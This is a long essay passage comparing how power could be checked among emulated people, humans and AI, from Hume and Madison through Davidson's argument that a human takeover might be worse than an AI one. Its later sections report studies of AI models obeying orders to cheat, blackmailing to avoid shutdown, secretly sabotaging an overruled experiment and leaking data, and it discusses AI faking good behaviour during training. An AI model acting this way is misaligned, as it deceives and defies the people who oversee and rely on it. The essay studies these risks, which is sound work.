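He seems to have changed his mind about editing emulated people. In 2023 he listed modifying them to be more aligned among the conditions society might set for letting them think faster or copy themselves. By 2025 he was calling such editing "brainwashing them into slavery" and a breach of their rights. He adds that anyone might one day choose emulation, for instance when terminally ill, so everybody has a reason to want emulated people treated fairly. The other safeguards he proposed in 2023 were bans on some upgrades, loss of mental privacy and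 close supervision by an aligned machine intelligence. Each needs an enforcer that emulated people cannot outwit.

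## The view that safety comes from law and balanced power, not good character

Dearnaley concluded that because humans are selfish, emulated people would need an aligned machine to govern them. Thinkers in an older political tradition share his low opinion of people but conclude that a society can be safe as long as nobody in it is strong enough to ignore everyone else.

### Governing as if everyone were a knave

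The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed a maxim from earlier political writers. Under this maxim, anyone designing a constitution should assume that every man is a knave who acts only from private interest, and should arrange the offices so that this interest leads him to serve the public. Without such arrangements, people depend on the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume considered no security at all. Alexander Hamilton, one of the founders of the United States, later took the maxim from Hume's essay.

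Hume did not believe that everyone is a knave, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He explained this by arguing that honour restrains people less when they act as a party. People behave better when they fear the contempt of those around them, but a member of a party can count on its approval for anything that helps it, and he soon learns to ignore his opponents. Voting makes this worse, because when self-interest sways most of a senate, the whole senate acts as if it had no honest members.

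The point about voting is weaker than the point about honour. Suppose each of 101 senators independently has a 60% chance of putting private interest first. The selfish side wins about 98% of the time. If the chance is 40%, it wins only about 2% of the time, so majority voting can make a mostly decent senate better than its average member. Hume simply asserts that self-interest will always sway the majority. Parties make his claim more plausible, because their members do not decide independently.

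James Madison defended the proposed American constitution on similar grounds in *Federalist 51* (1788). He wanted to stop any one branch of government from absorbing the others by giving the people who ran each branch the legal means and a personal motive to resist. A senator who cares about his own importance will defend the Senate's powers against a president, even if he cares nothing for liberty. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," Madison wrote. He and Dearnaley agree that people are not angels, but Madison's remedy was to have ordinary people watch one another.

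In the earlier model of temptation, a 30% chance of a penalty was barely enough to deter the official from theft. If three rivals each independently have a 30% chance of exposing the theft, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The official could bribe two of them and still have as much reason to refrain as before. This works only if the rivals are separate people with separate interests, because three copies of one emulated person might well all accept the same bribe.

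### Law in place of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson applied this way of thinking to machines in *Prefer Law To Values*. He had just attended a workshop where most of about two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed the larger point. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would want to live near people she knew and liked, in a place with work for her skills, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, and would not choose a country by how its residents answered a survey of values. Likewise, he argued, citizens deciding which immigrants to admit should care mostly about whether they are capable and obey the law.

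Hanson allowed that values matter a little. Newcomers who love hiking will crowd the trails, very unhappy ones might revolt, and in a democracy a large group could vote to overturn the law that protects everyone else. He also saw that people might readily deny legal protection to those who changed form. When he asked his students how they would treat him if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges.

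He expected the argument to hold even after robots became vastly more capable than humans. People would then be like pensioners choosing a country to retire to. They would have little labour to sell, but could live comfortably on their property if the robots kept peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves. The shared law presumably matters because robots that relied on property rights would not want to weaken those rights by robbing humans.

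That last step is doubtful. Slave-owning societies had elaborate property laws that protected owners from one another and gave slaves almost nothing, so a ruling group can uphold the law among its own members while excluding everyone else. Pensioners are also protected by more than the law, because they vote, many have working children, and workers expect to grow old themselves. Emulated people might feel some loyalty to biological humans because they remember being biological, but few would expect to need a pension in a human body.

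A reader of Hanson's post argued that fair markets arose only when people stopped elites from cheating, so a law that protects everyone must include effective ways to prevent the centralisation of power.

### Policing emulated people

Hanson wrote about robots in general, but his argument seems to fit emulated people better than other machines. In the mailing-list exchange *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, Sandberg (2011) argued that society could police emulations or influence them through markets, but could not do either with a single dominant machine. He wrote, "We have good experience in building communities and complex societies out of unfriendly humans."

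His case depends on how quickly one agent could get ahead. A program that rapidly improved itself might advance faster than society could respond, and since rival projects would probably be well behind, a single set of motives would determine most of the future. Sandberg thought emulated people would advance more gradually. A copied brain is messy and expensive to run, so its owner could run more copies or run them faster, but making the mind itself more intelligent would be slow. Many emulated people would probably still be competing, and the usual ways of keeping unreliable humans working together would still apply to them.

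Sandberg called this a loose summary of several years of discussion and said that huge numbers of copies of one person might be an exception. His claim about slowness is also limited because he meant slow by the standards of the emulated society, which might run very fast. At a thousand times human speed (an illustrative figure), a trial that took a human court six months would last 500 years for an emulated defendant. Emulated police and judges would have to do most of the law enforcement, and biological people would depend on them to do it well.

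### Neighbours with other values

Carlsmith also shifts the focus from character to power in the debate about AI. People who discuss alignment often imagine one agent becoming dictator of the universe and remaking it to suit its values. In *An even deeper atheism*, he observes that this is frightening whoever the agent is. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody can impose their own on everyone else. On this view, the alignment problem is partly a problem about the balance of power. Carlsmith thinks shared norms also help keep the peace, and he warns that seeing the problem this way is little comfort if AI upsets the balance.

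Barnett compared new AIs with ordinary births in a reply to this essay. He agreed that he could expect poor treatment if every powerful agent were indifferent to him. But he thought a world of 8 billion people was no worse for him than one of 800 million would be, although his relative power is ten times smaller. He also doubted that he would be worse off among 80 billion agents of human ability, 90% of them AIs, or alongside 8 billion AIs that were on average nine times as powerful as a human. In either world, humans would have about a tenth of the total power.

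He distinguishes a person's share of the world from what that share can buy. Suppose, for illustration, that the population doubles and the larger workforce raises output per person by 20%. The average person's share of output halves, but she can buy 20% more than before.

Another commenter replied that a smaller population might eventually reach the same wealth and keep a larger share of a very long future. Barnett answered that without rapid progress he would die before then. He accepted that growth might stop being worthwhile at some population size, and that his argument could fail if the AIs were warlike, formed a natural coalition against humans or did not join human culture. He also admitted that newcomers change a society's values, but thought higher incomes were worth it. He said he would rather live in an America with 1950s values and four times the income than in the America of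 the 2020s. People whom 1950s America barred from voting or from most jobs might choose differently.

Births are also an unusually gentle way to add agents to a society. Babies arrive weak, one at a time, and spend about two decades learning the customs of the people around them. Emulated people would arrive as adults, and an owner with enough hardware could add a million of them in a day. They would already know the customs, but the institutions that absorb newcomers would have had no time to adjust.

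### What the checks depend on

Hume, Hanson and Sandberg all rely on conditions that human societies have usually met without trying. One is a rough parity of strength. Hume thought people were so nearly equal in body, and even in mind before education, that only their own consent could first have brought them under any authority. Ivana Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, discusses a passage in which Hume imagines us living among rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, notes that Hume would not even call our dealings with them a society, because a society supposes some degree of equality.

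Parity can hold among agents of unequal strength, as long as none could beat the alliance that the others would form and the others would have time to form it. In a town of a thousand people, someone ten times as strong as each neighbour would lose to any eleven who joined forces, but someone two thousand times as strong could defeat all the others together. Fast emulated people might act before an alliance formed. A superorganism, a group of copies whose members accept deletion for the group's aims, could fight as one very strong agent.

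Differences in ability also make offices harder to design. Hume complained that nobody could determine the right amount of power for the British crown, because the same powers might be too great for one king and too small for another. He thought republics had steadier checks, since the members of large assemblies are nearly equal in capacity. An office that was safe for an ordinary person might be far too powerful for an emulated human who could think for a month between two questions from a journalist.

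The second condition is that rulers need the cooperation of the people they rule. Hume argues in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, because they outnumber their rulers. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects "like brute beasts", but he still had to persuade his guards to follow him.

The last condition is enforceable law. A court must be able to identify the offender, decide in time, and impose a penalty that the offender minds. Each is harder with emulated people. A witness may be unable to tell which of fifty copies committed a crime, and the threat of deletion may not trouble someone with a saved copy elsewhere. Enforcement also depends on the other two conditions, because a court can do little against a ruler who is stronger than everyone else and needs nobody's help.

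### When rulers stop needing people

Automation could remove the need for cooperation even if nobody intended it to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work. They think the second influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

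In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed near 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States also need workers to tax, clerks and soldiers, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed governments to be more responsive to their citizens.

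If AI did most of this work more cheaply, firms that kept their human employees would lose to firms that replaced them. Governments that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. The firms could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. This could all happen without anyone wanting a takeover. People might have high incomes for a while and still lose their influence over what the economy produced, and in the worst case they might be unable to afford land, energy or food.

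Several autocracies live largely on oil revenue and tax their citizens lightly, which fits the argument. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive the loss of one kind of dependence on citizens. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army.

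Automation could also make a deliberate coup easier by removing people who might refuse to take part. Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders to obey, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If machines that obey the plotter replace fifteen of the commanders, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and if they replace all twenty, it is 100%. Real coups can survive a few refusals, so these figures are only illustrative, but each replacement still leaves the plotter with one fewer person to persuade.

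Emulated soldiers and workers could refuse orders as people do, but their refusal would be a weaker check on a ruler who controlled their files. He could restore a rebel from a copy saved before the rebellion, or fill the whole army with copies of one loyal soldier, so he would have to win over his guards only once.

Emulation could weaken biological people's position, as other forms of AI could. If emulated workers did every job faster and for less, biological people would lose their economic leverage even though human minds were still doing the work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about the bargaining power of the people automation displaces, and the character of their replacements matters mainly if they choose to share what they gain.

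### Rivals with bad values

A balance of power could survive all this and still leave most people badly off. Carlsmith objects to the idea that having many AIs with different values would solve the problem of one dominant AI. If one AI wants to fill the universe with staples and another wants thumbtacks, their rivalry may stop either from taking everything, but neither has reason to leave room for humans. Adding more AIs does not help much if good values are a very narrow target, because more badly aimed darts will still rarely hit it. He therefore thinks that those with good values need some power, at least enough to protect themselves, though they need not rule.

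The same can happen among humans. A king and his barons may check one another for generations while the serfs gain little. The serfs' position improves when one side needs their labour or their support in a fight, or when somebody powerful cares what happens to them. If automation removes that need, people in the serfs' position can depend only on somebody powerful caring about them.

Agents with good values might also hold a shrinking share of power over time. In a talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith worries that agents who care about beauty or preventing suffering could lose out to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. Someone who spends a tenth of her resources on helping others has less left for expansion than a rival who spends nothing on it. One reply to the talk gave about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space. If so,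 slower-growing groups could keep what they already held, although faster-growing ones might still take most of what nobody had claimed.

Hume's own example also depends on some decency. He thought the House of Commons could have taken over the whole British government because it controlled the money. He argued that it did not because a takeover would have gone against the interests of most of its members, many of whom hoped for offices that only the crown could give. But he wrote that the crown could command the house when "assisted by the honest and disinterested part" of it. For example, in a house of 500, the crown might win 200 members with offices and still need 51 disinterested members for a majority.

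## The view that machine intelligence could hold power better than people

If people came to depend on the goodwill of whoever held power, they would benefit from being able to choose what that ruler cared about. Voters can pick the kindest candidate but cannot change his motives, whereas the makers of a machine intelligence shape its motives. Some people conclude that a machine could be a safer ruler than a person.

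In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson defends a limited version of this view. He compares two kinds of takeover, in which one agent or a small group seizes lasting control over the world. In one, a person uses AI to take over, and in the other, an AI takes over for itself. He worries about both, but leans towards thinking that the AI would do less harm. He calls the essay a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions.

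### What training rewards

Davidson starts from the premise that humans fall far short of their own moral standards. He thinks the AI models of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than people, because the processes that shaped them rewarded different behaviour. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and cruelty often benefited them. Upbringing and social life correct some of this, but nobody can read a child's thoughts or watch an adult all day, so people still benefit from many small selfish acts.

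AI developers have more control. They first train a language model to predict vast amounts of human writing, including plenty that is selfish or malicious. Then they adjust it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds they like more common. Davidson points out that developers use this stage to make models helpful, harmless and honest, and that they can monitor what a model does and even some of its reasoning. Developers may still accidentally reward deception if a model makes its work look better than it is and the raters believe it. He expects this risk to grow as AI overtakes human ability, but hopes that "bootstrapping" might help, presumably by using AIs that people already trust to check more capable ones.

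One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* compared AI developers with restaurant chains, which often serve customers better than individual owners do because one bad incident damages every branch. The commenter argued that a developer likewise has a strong reason to train its model well, because millions of copies are in use and a flaw in the model would affect them all.

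A more serious reply was that training rewards kind behaviour whatever its motive. An AI clever enough to understand its situation would behave well during training even if it cared nothing for people, because doing so earns the reward and postpones any conflict until it can win. Its developers could not then tell it from a kind AI. The same problem arises with people who live under good laws, but there are historical examples of what some people do once laws no longer bind them, and nobody has seen an AI in that position.

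Davidson's other claim about character is that humans are more likely than AIs to do evil out of sadism or revenge. Developers will try not to encourage such motives in AI, and an AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to acquire them. A commenter added envy, religious dogma and the defence of hierarchy as human reasons for hurting people, and noted that causing suffering does not help achieve most goals. An indifferent machine might kill everyone in its way without tormenting anyone. This is a strong reason to prefer the machine if some tyrannies would be worse than extinction. It is a weaker reason if powerful agents threaten one another, because an AI could carry out a cruel threat, without enjoying it, to make its next threat credible.

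Davidson also expects an AI ruler to make fewer disastrous mistakes, such as bungling threats between powerful agents or mishandling inventions that could destroy civilisation, because an AI able to seize the world would have to be extremely capable. He thinks this advantage matters a great deal. He grants that a human ruler could do equally well by following good AI advice, but might not listen.

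### Comparing the ones who would seize power

Most humans would never try to take over the world, and perhaps most AIs wouldn't either, so Davidson says we should compare the humans and AIs that would. He thinks we know fairly well how much human values vary, but far less about what future AIs will value. He expects an AI to be nicer than a person on average, but the range of possible AI values is wide, and a takeover would be evidence that the AI's values were at the bad end of that range.

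AI could be nicer than humans on average and still be more likely to seize power. Suppose, for illustration, that niceness follows a bell curve. Humans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because we are unsure what kind of AI developers will produce. If anyone whose niceness is below −2 seizes power when the chance comes, about 2.3% of humans and 6.7% of AIs would do so.

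On a bell curve, the average of everyone below a cut-off is the mean minus the standard deviation times a multiplier, which depends on how many standard deviations the cut-off is below the mean. The human cut-off is two standard deviations below the mean, so the multiplier is 2.37 and the average is 0 − 1 × 2.37, or about −2.4. The AI cut-off is one and a half standard deviations below the mean, so the multiplier is 1.94 and the average is 1 − 2 × 1.94, or about −2.9. Although AIs are nicer than humans on average, the AIs that take over are therefore worse on average than the humans who do.

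Davidson draws a graph with this shape but says its cut-off is not quite right. In his view, whether someone seizes power depends less on their goals than on their restraint, meaning a drive to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom. An agent with admirable plans for the world might take it over to carry them out. Developers try to train AI to have a kind of restraint called corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction and control. An AI takeover would show that this training had failed, but the training meant to give the AI good values might still have partly worked.

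If restraint in the example has the same means, spreads and cut-off as niceness, and takeover depends on restraint alone, the result depends on the correlation between the two traits. The correlation is 1 if they always go together and 0 if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The average niceness of those who take over is the mean minus the correlation times the spread times the multiplier. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 0 − 0.5 × 1 × 2.37, or about −1.19, for humans and 1 − 0.5 × 2 × 1.94, or about −0.94, for AI.

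| Correlation between restraint and niceness | Humans who take over | AIs that take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.66 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| 1 | −2.4 | −2.9 |

The order reverses at a correlation of about 0.66. Nobody has measured the correlation, and it could differ between humans and AI. If it were 0.8 for humans and 0.5 for AI, the human usurpers would average −1.9 and the AIs −0.9. The answer also depends on how much humans differ morally. Davidson argues that they vary massively, and that those who would seize power are likely to come from the worst end. If the human spread is 1.5 instead of 1, AI does better at every correlation below about 0.85.

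The AIs that take over also vary more in niceness than the human usurpers. At a correlation of 0.5, about 30% of the AIs are nicer than the average human, compared with about 9% of the usurpers. About 4% of the AIs score below −4, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the usurpers. The AI is therefore more likely to be a good ruler and also much more likely to be an appalling one. The importance of that second risk depends on how much worse −4 is than −2 for the people living under the ruler. If a ruler at −2 already kills or enslaves almost everyone, one at −4 can't do much more harm.

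The comparison also depends on which humans would take power. One commenter thought Davidson's argument was a good reason to protect the files that contain a powerful AI, because a person who would steal them is probably worse than the people who built it. Keeping the files secure would leave a better group of humans who could take control, while an AI that took over would still be one willing to scheme against people. Another reader accepted most of Davidson's arguments and concluded from them that a human takeover would be better on average.

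### Whether a machine's values would be alien

The AI's wide spread in the example represents the fear that its values might be alien. Davidson doubts they would be. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AIs both learn, so even a power-seeking AI would pursue something people could recognise and mostly approve of.

A commenter objected that trained systems often learn goals their trainers didn't intend, and that nobody should expect those goals to make sense to humans. Another participant replied that an AI could fail to learn the intended goal and still learn one that is natural to express in human concepts. The objector accepted this as a reasonable criticism and said that in simple cases researchers can usually identify and describe the mistaken goal, as when a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. The objector still expected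 the goals of more complex systems to be harder to put into words, but admitted to having no strong evidence. The distinction helps Davidson's argument only a little, because an AI with an understandable goal, such as filling the galaxy with rulers, would be no better to live under than one whose goals made no sense to humans.

The commenter evhub thought the argument was right only if alignment is easy. He considered it sound for models that learn mostly from human text with a little feedback, but he expected developers to rely much more on rewarding results, as OpenAI did with its o1 model, and thought such systems would be harder to align. Davidson agreed that the difficulty of alignment affects the chance of a takeover and asked whether it also affects how bad the takeover would be. Evhub answered that it does. In the example, harder alignment would lower the AI's mean, and without its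 advantage of 1 the AI would do worse than the human at every correlation above zero.

This view matters to anyone deciding whether to work on alignment. One commenter pointed out that such work makes a difference mainly when success and failure are close. A nearly aligned AI might keep some human values. The choice is then between that AI and whoever would control an aligned one, so a paperclip maximiser may be the wrong comparison.

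### Extinction and second chances

Even an AI that was nicer than people on average might be a worse choice if it was more likely to kill everyone. One reader argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas many of the goals an AI might acquire by mistake would lead to extinction as a side effect. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to show what he would do with it, since past conquerors needed soldiers and workers and so had to keep people alive. This reader thought Hitler might plausibly have killed more than 95% of humanity if he had been able to replace anyone he liked with machines.

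They then disagreed about whether a dictator would want other people around. The first reader thought that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want comes from other humans, such as love or the sight of everyone cowering, and that they would not accept an imitation. The second expected AIs to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive company than humans, so a ruler who did not care about people would not need them. Neither had evidence for their view, and even a ruler who wanted human company might be content with a few thousand people.

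Survivors of a human tyranny would at least have a chance of better times. If, for illustration, a tyranny had a 5% chance of ending in each century, it would have a 40% chance of ending within a thousand years and a 99% chance within nine thousand. Extinction would be permanent. A commenter suggested that most human takeovers would be more recoverable than most AI takeovers, because a human can die, can change his mind and may care about other people for their own sake. When someone asked why a human dictator wouldn't get an AI to make his power permanent, the commenter agreed that he would try, and might become immortal, but still thought a human would be easier to remove or persuade than an AI.

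An emulated ruler would lose much of this advantage. Saved copies would protect him from death, and if he noticed himself softening, he could restore an earlier version of himself. He would also keep any taste for revenge. On these points a biological tyrant looks safer than an emulated one, so Davidson's preference for the machine is easier to defend when the alternative is an emulated person.

### Davidson's doubts about automated tasks

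Davidson based his optimism on models that had learned how to behave in conversation with people, and he doubts that future models will learn in the same way. Developers are running out of internet text, so he expects a very large share of future training to be on tasks such as writing software, playing games and doing AI research, where a program scores the results and kindness is not rewarded. This training would favour drives that make an AI productive, such as making progress every minute, using resources efficiently and avoiding anything the task does not need. He imagines that an AI might even come to dislike seeing a clock that shows it is running late.

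If an AI with drives like these took over, it might use most of the universe for something with no value to people. Davidson still expects it to care somewhat about being helpful and honest, because developers would add some of the older kind of training, perhaps at the end. It probably would not be selfish or cruel unless a badly designed score had rewarded those traits. In the worked example, such drives would lower AI's mean towards the human mean without giving AI the human vices.

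The problem would vary by industry. An AI that worked as a counsellor or teacher would get a lot of training in how to treat people, while one that designed factories might get little. Davidson suggests training an AI software engineer in a virtual company with colleagues and customers, where people would sometimes assess how it behaved as well as whether its code ran. He thinks this would make the AI less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to create a good future if it did take over.

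### Orders to cheat

Most of this argument is about AIs that do not exist yet, but researchers can test whether present ones are more honest than people. The most direct comparison so far is *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In one part of the study, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report the rolls for them. The researchers gave these instructions to AI models and also paid 975 other people to follow them.

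People and machines nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest, but machines were more likely to obey instructions to cheat as much as possible. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study, reports that 42% of people obeyed the instructions to cheat, while GPT-4 did so in 93% of cases. A second task asked for a tax return on money the participants had earned, with the tax going to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, 26% of people and 61% of machine agents obeyed. In both tasks, the people who refused to cheat gave up money by doing so, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied.

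Köbis and colleagues attribute the gap to a moral discomfort that people feel, and machines do not, at seeing themselves as cheats. This fits the lost-wallet experiment, in which honesty seemed to depend partly on people's reluctance to feel like thieves. Köbis and colleagues also tested two kinds of warning. A flat ban on misreporting the dice, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating much more reliably than a general reminder about fairness and integrity based on values that the AI companies themselves claim, but a developer cannot write such a ban for every possible wrong.

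Davidson could reply that these machines cheated because somebody asked them to, not for themselves, and that an AI that always obeys will not seize power on its own. But such an AI would be very useful to a person who wanted to seize power. If the commanders in the earlier coup example refused illegal orders as often as the study's agents refused to cheat at dice, the probability that all five would obey would be 0.42⁵, or about 1%, for humans and 0.93⁵, or about 70%, for machines. These figures are only illustrative, because lying about a die for a few cents is very different from firing on a crowd. Still, the study makes a human takeover with machine help look easier, and gives little information about how an AI would behave as ruler.

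The study also found that people can become less honest when they delegate to machines. When participants reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. When they let a machine do the reporting and set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full honesty. A ruler who governed through machines could similarly have people robbed by setting a target, without ordering the theft.

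The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones have similar faults. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, April 2026) describes a test of 16 recent models in a simulated company, where obeying the employer meant hiding evidence of fraud and harm to protect the company's profits. Most of the models explicitly chose to suppress the evidence. Some resisted strongly, so machines do not inevitably go along with a crime.

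### Games with nothing at stake

Researchers have also had AI models play the games that economists use to measure generosity. A commenter on Davidson's essay collected some of these studies, all of which used models from 2024 or earlier. In the dictator game, GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people did. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time and humans about 37%.

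Other models were less generous. In one experiment, successive generations of AI agents could give to one another and see how the others had recently behaved. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate reliably, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up giving nothing. The commenter guessed that Claude was probably more altruistic than the typical Western person and that most other models were about the same as people or slightly worse.

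The comparison is weak, as the commenter recognised, because the models had no money to win or lose and no use for it. The games may show that a model has learned what a fair person would say, but they provide little evidence about whether it would remain fair if fairness prevented it from achieving a goal.

### Blackmail

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published tests in which a model worked as an agent inside a fictional company, learned that people there planned to shut it down, and could blackmail someone to stop them. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Llama 4 did so only 12% of the time, according to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*. In a more severe scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived",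 a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die.

These rates lack a human baseline. Critics have complained that the scenario made blackmail as tempting as possible, and that many sane people would do the same if it were the only way to save their lives. That may well be true, but without a test on people nobody can say whether 96% is worse than the human rate. A fair test would be hard to design, because volunteers who face deletion in a role-playing game know they will survive. The model may also have treated the scenario as fiction, though Anthropic's researchers would still not want a model that blackmails people whenever it thinks a situation is fictional.

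Another reply to Davidson was that AIs seem nice because they have not faced human incentives, and would behave much like people if they did. In *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026), researchers gave three AIs the blackmail test and told them the chance, from 0 to 95%, that someone would audit their actions. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated chance rose. Under the earlier model of temptation, the AIs were responding to the chance of a penalty, though they may also have read the mention of an audit as an instruction to behave. Either way, good behaviour that depends on supervision would not protect people from a machine that ruled alone.

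In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the test. The company thinks the behaviour came mainly from the original training on human text, and that later training had failed to suppress it because nearly all of that training used ordinary conversations. The models had learned to be pleasant in a chat, but this did not fully carry over to working as an agent. Davidson had feared something similar, and he may have relied too much on chatbots' politeness.

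The way Anthropic fixed the fault supports his belief that developers can shape an AI's character. Training a model on examples in which an AI resisted temptation reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a small set of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a moral dilemma. These conversations were quite unlike the tests, which makes it more plausible that the model had learned something general.

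There are two reasons for caution. First, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on situations close to the test, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike that training. Second, Anthropic checked that the improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but only on tasks aimed at making models harmless, not on the long stretches of automated technical work that worried Davidson. The company acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

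### Breaking rules for good reasons

The worked example treated restraint and niceness as separate traits, and tests suggest that an AI can have one without the other. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory, each as a research agent. The agent had objected on welfare grounds to an experiment that might remove an AI's ability to report on itself, and the project's leader had overruled the objection. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each model.

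Most of the models sometimes stopped or altered the experiment without permission, usually telling the team what they had done. One model intervened in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this in 11, for example by secretly feeding the program blank data. Ten of the twelve models never hid an intervention. In a different scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead his investors in one run. In another run, it leaked information from his computer to a lawyer and warned the investors.

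An agent that warns the victims of a fraud seems to care about them more than one that deletes the evidence, but it also acts against its user's orders because it is sure that it is right. A far more capable AI with this disposition might take over the world with good intentions. How well it ruled might then depend on whether its moral judgement was sound. Dearnaley saw the same danger in a very moral person with superhuman powers of persuasion.

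Lynch and colleagues warn against treating the rates as a ranking, since they searched deliberately for failures and tailored the scenarios to particular models. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test, although the main examples come from runs in which this did not happen. As with blackmail, no one tested human researchers in the same position. Some people would sabotage an experiment they thought was cruel, and many others would admire them for it.

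Agents have also acted without permission outside simulated stories. Lynch and colleagues mention one that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer to make him change his mind after he rejected its code. Anthropic disclosed unintended actions that its models had taken during evaluations and internal use. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) covered further unauthorised actions, some involving deception, in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI replied that the institute's test conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for building and securing tests.

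These disclosures are hard to use for comparing AI agents with people. Companies and testers report the failures they find, but nobody counts how often an agent could have broken a rule and didn't. Employees also exceed their authority, and most employers never publish a report on it. The disclosures do show that the restraint of AI agents in 2026 was unreliable, and in Davidson's account, restraint determines whether an AI would seize power.

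### A machine with a term of office

People who would trust a machine with power may not want it to rule alone or forever. One commenter, who had begun muttering "Claude for President" when government frustrated him, suggested an AI guardian as a branch of a world government. It would serve a fixed term, after which people could elect a different model or abolish the post. When he asked Claude Sonnet 3.6 how it would behave in the role, it answered that it would hesitate to take power, want extensive checks, and try to make itself unnecessary.

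Almost any candidate for office, human or machine, would give the same answer, so it is weak evidence. A better argument for the proposal is that developers can stop training a model and keep it exactly as it is, so it might escape the gradual corruption that people fear in human rulers. Another commenter suggested that the machine need not be a genius, provided it was well aligned and could prevent anyone from building something more powerful.

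A machine that cannot become corrupt also cannot learn from its mistakes between elections, and every copy would share any flaw it had. It would leave office only if someone could force it to. The audit experiment suggests that current models behave better when they expect to be checked. A machine guardian would therefore need a body of people able to inspect it and switch it off, and those people would hold a good deal of power themselves.

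## How common the desire for power is, and what power does to people

Anyone who could switch off a machine ruler would have great power, and so would whoever owned the first emulated workers. How much the rest of us should fear them depends on whether they would want to dominate others and on what power would do to them.

### Control over others and freedom from them

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that all people have a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only in death. He attributed this more to insecurity than to greed, since even a person who might be content with moderate power could not be sure of keeping it without getting more. Even kings, he wrote, work to secure their power through laws at home and wars abroad. On this account, a struggle for power can break out among people who have no wish to rule. For example, two farmers who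 want only to keep their own land may each buy a gun because the other might, and end up fighting over both farms.

In 2016 the psychologist Joris Lammers and three colleagues published nine studies, carried out in Europe, the United States and India, of what people want from a powerful position. Such a position can offer both influence over others and autonomy, meaning freedom from others' influence. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, but those who experienced it as influence did not. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not. The team concluded that people seek power mostly to control their own lives.

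*Allure of Power* (2025) cites experiments by economists in which people hold on to the right to make a decision even when this does not earn them more. Some economists attribute this to a liking for autonomy, others to an illusion of control. The paper also notes that economists have largely ignored the attraction of controlling what happens to other people, although politicians, teachers, parents and the moderators of online forums all exercise it. People may want such control partly because they care how much others get. Someone might seek office so that the poor have more, or so that his enemies have less.

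A wish for autonomy can still lead to domination, because someone who wants nobody to be able to interfere with him must control everyone strong enough to interfere. Lammers's result also describes what people want on the whole, and the exceptions may matter most. If one person in fifty wanted influence for its own sake (an illustrative figure), a country of ten million would have 200,000 such people, and they would probably try hardest for high office.

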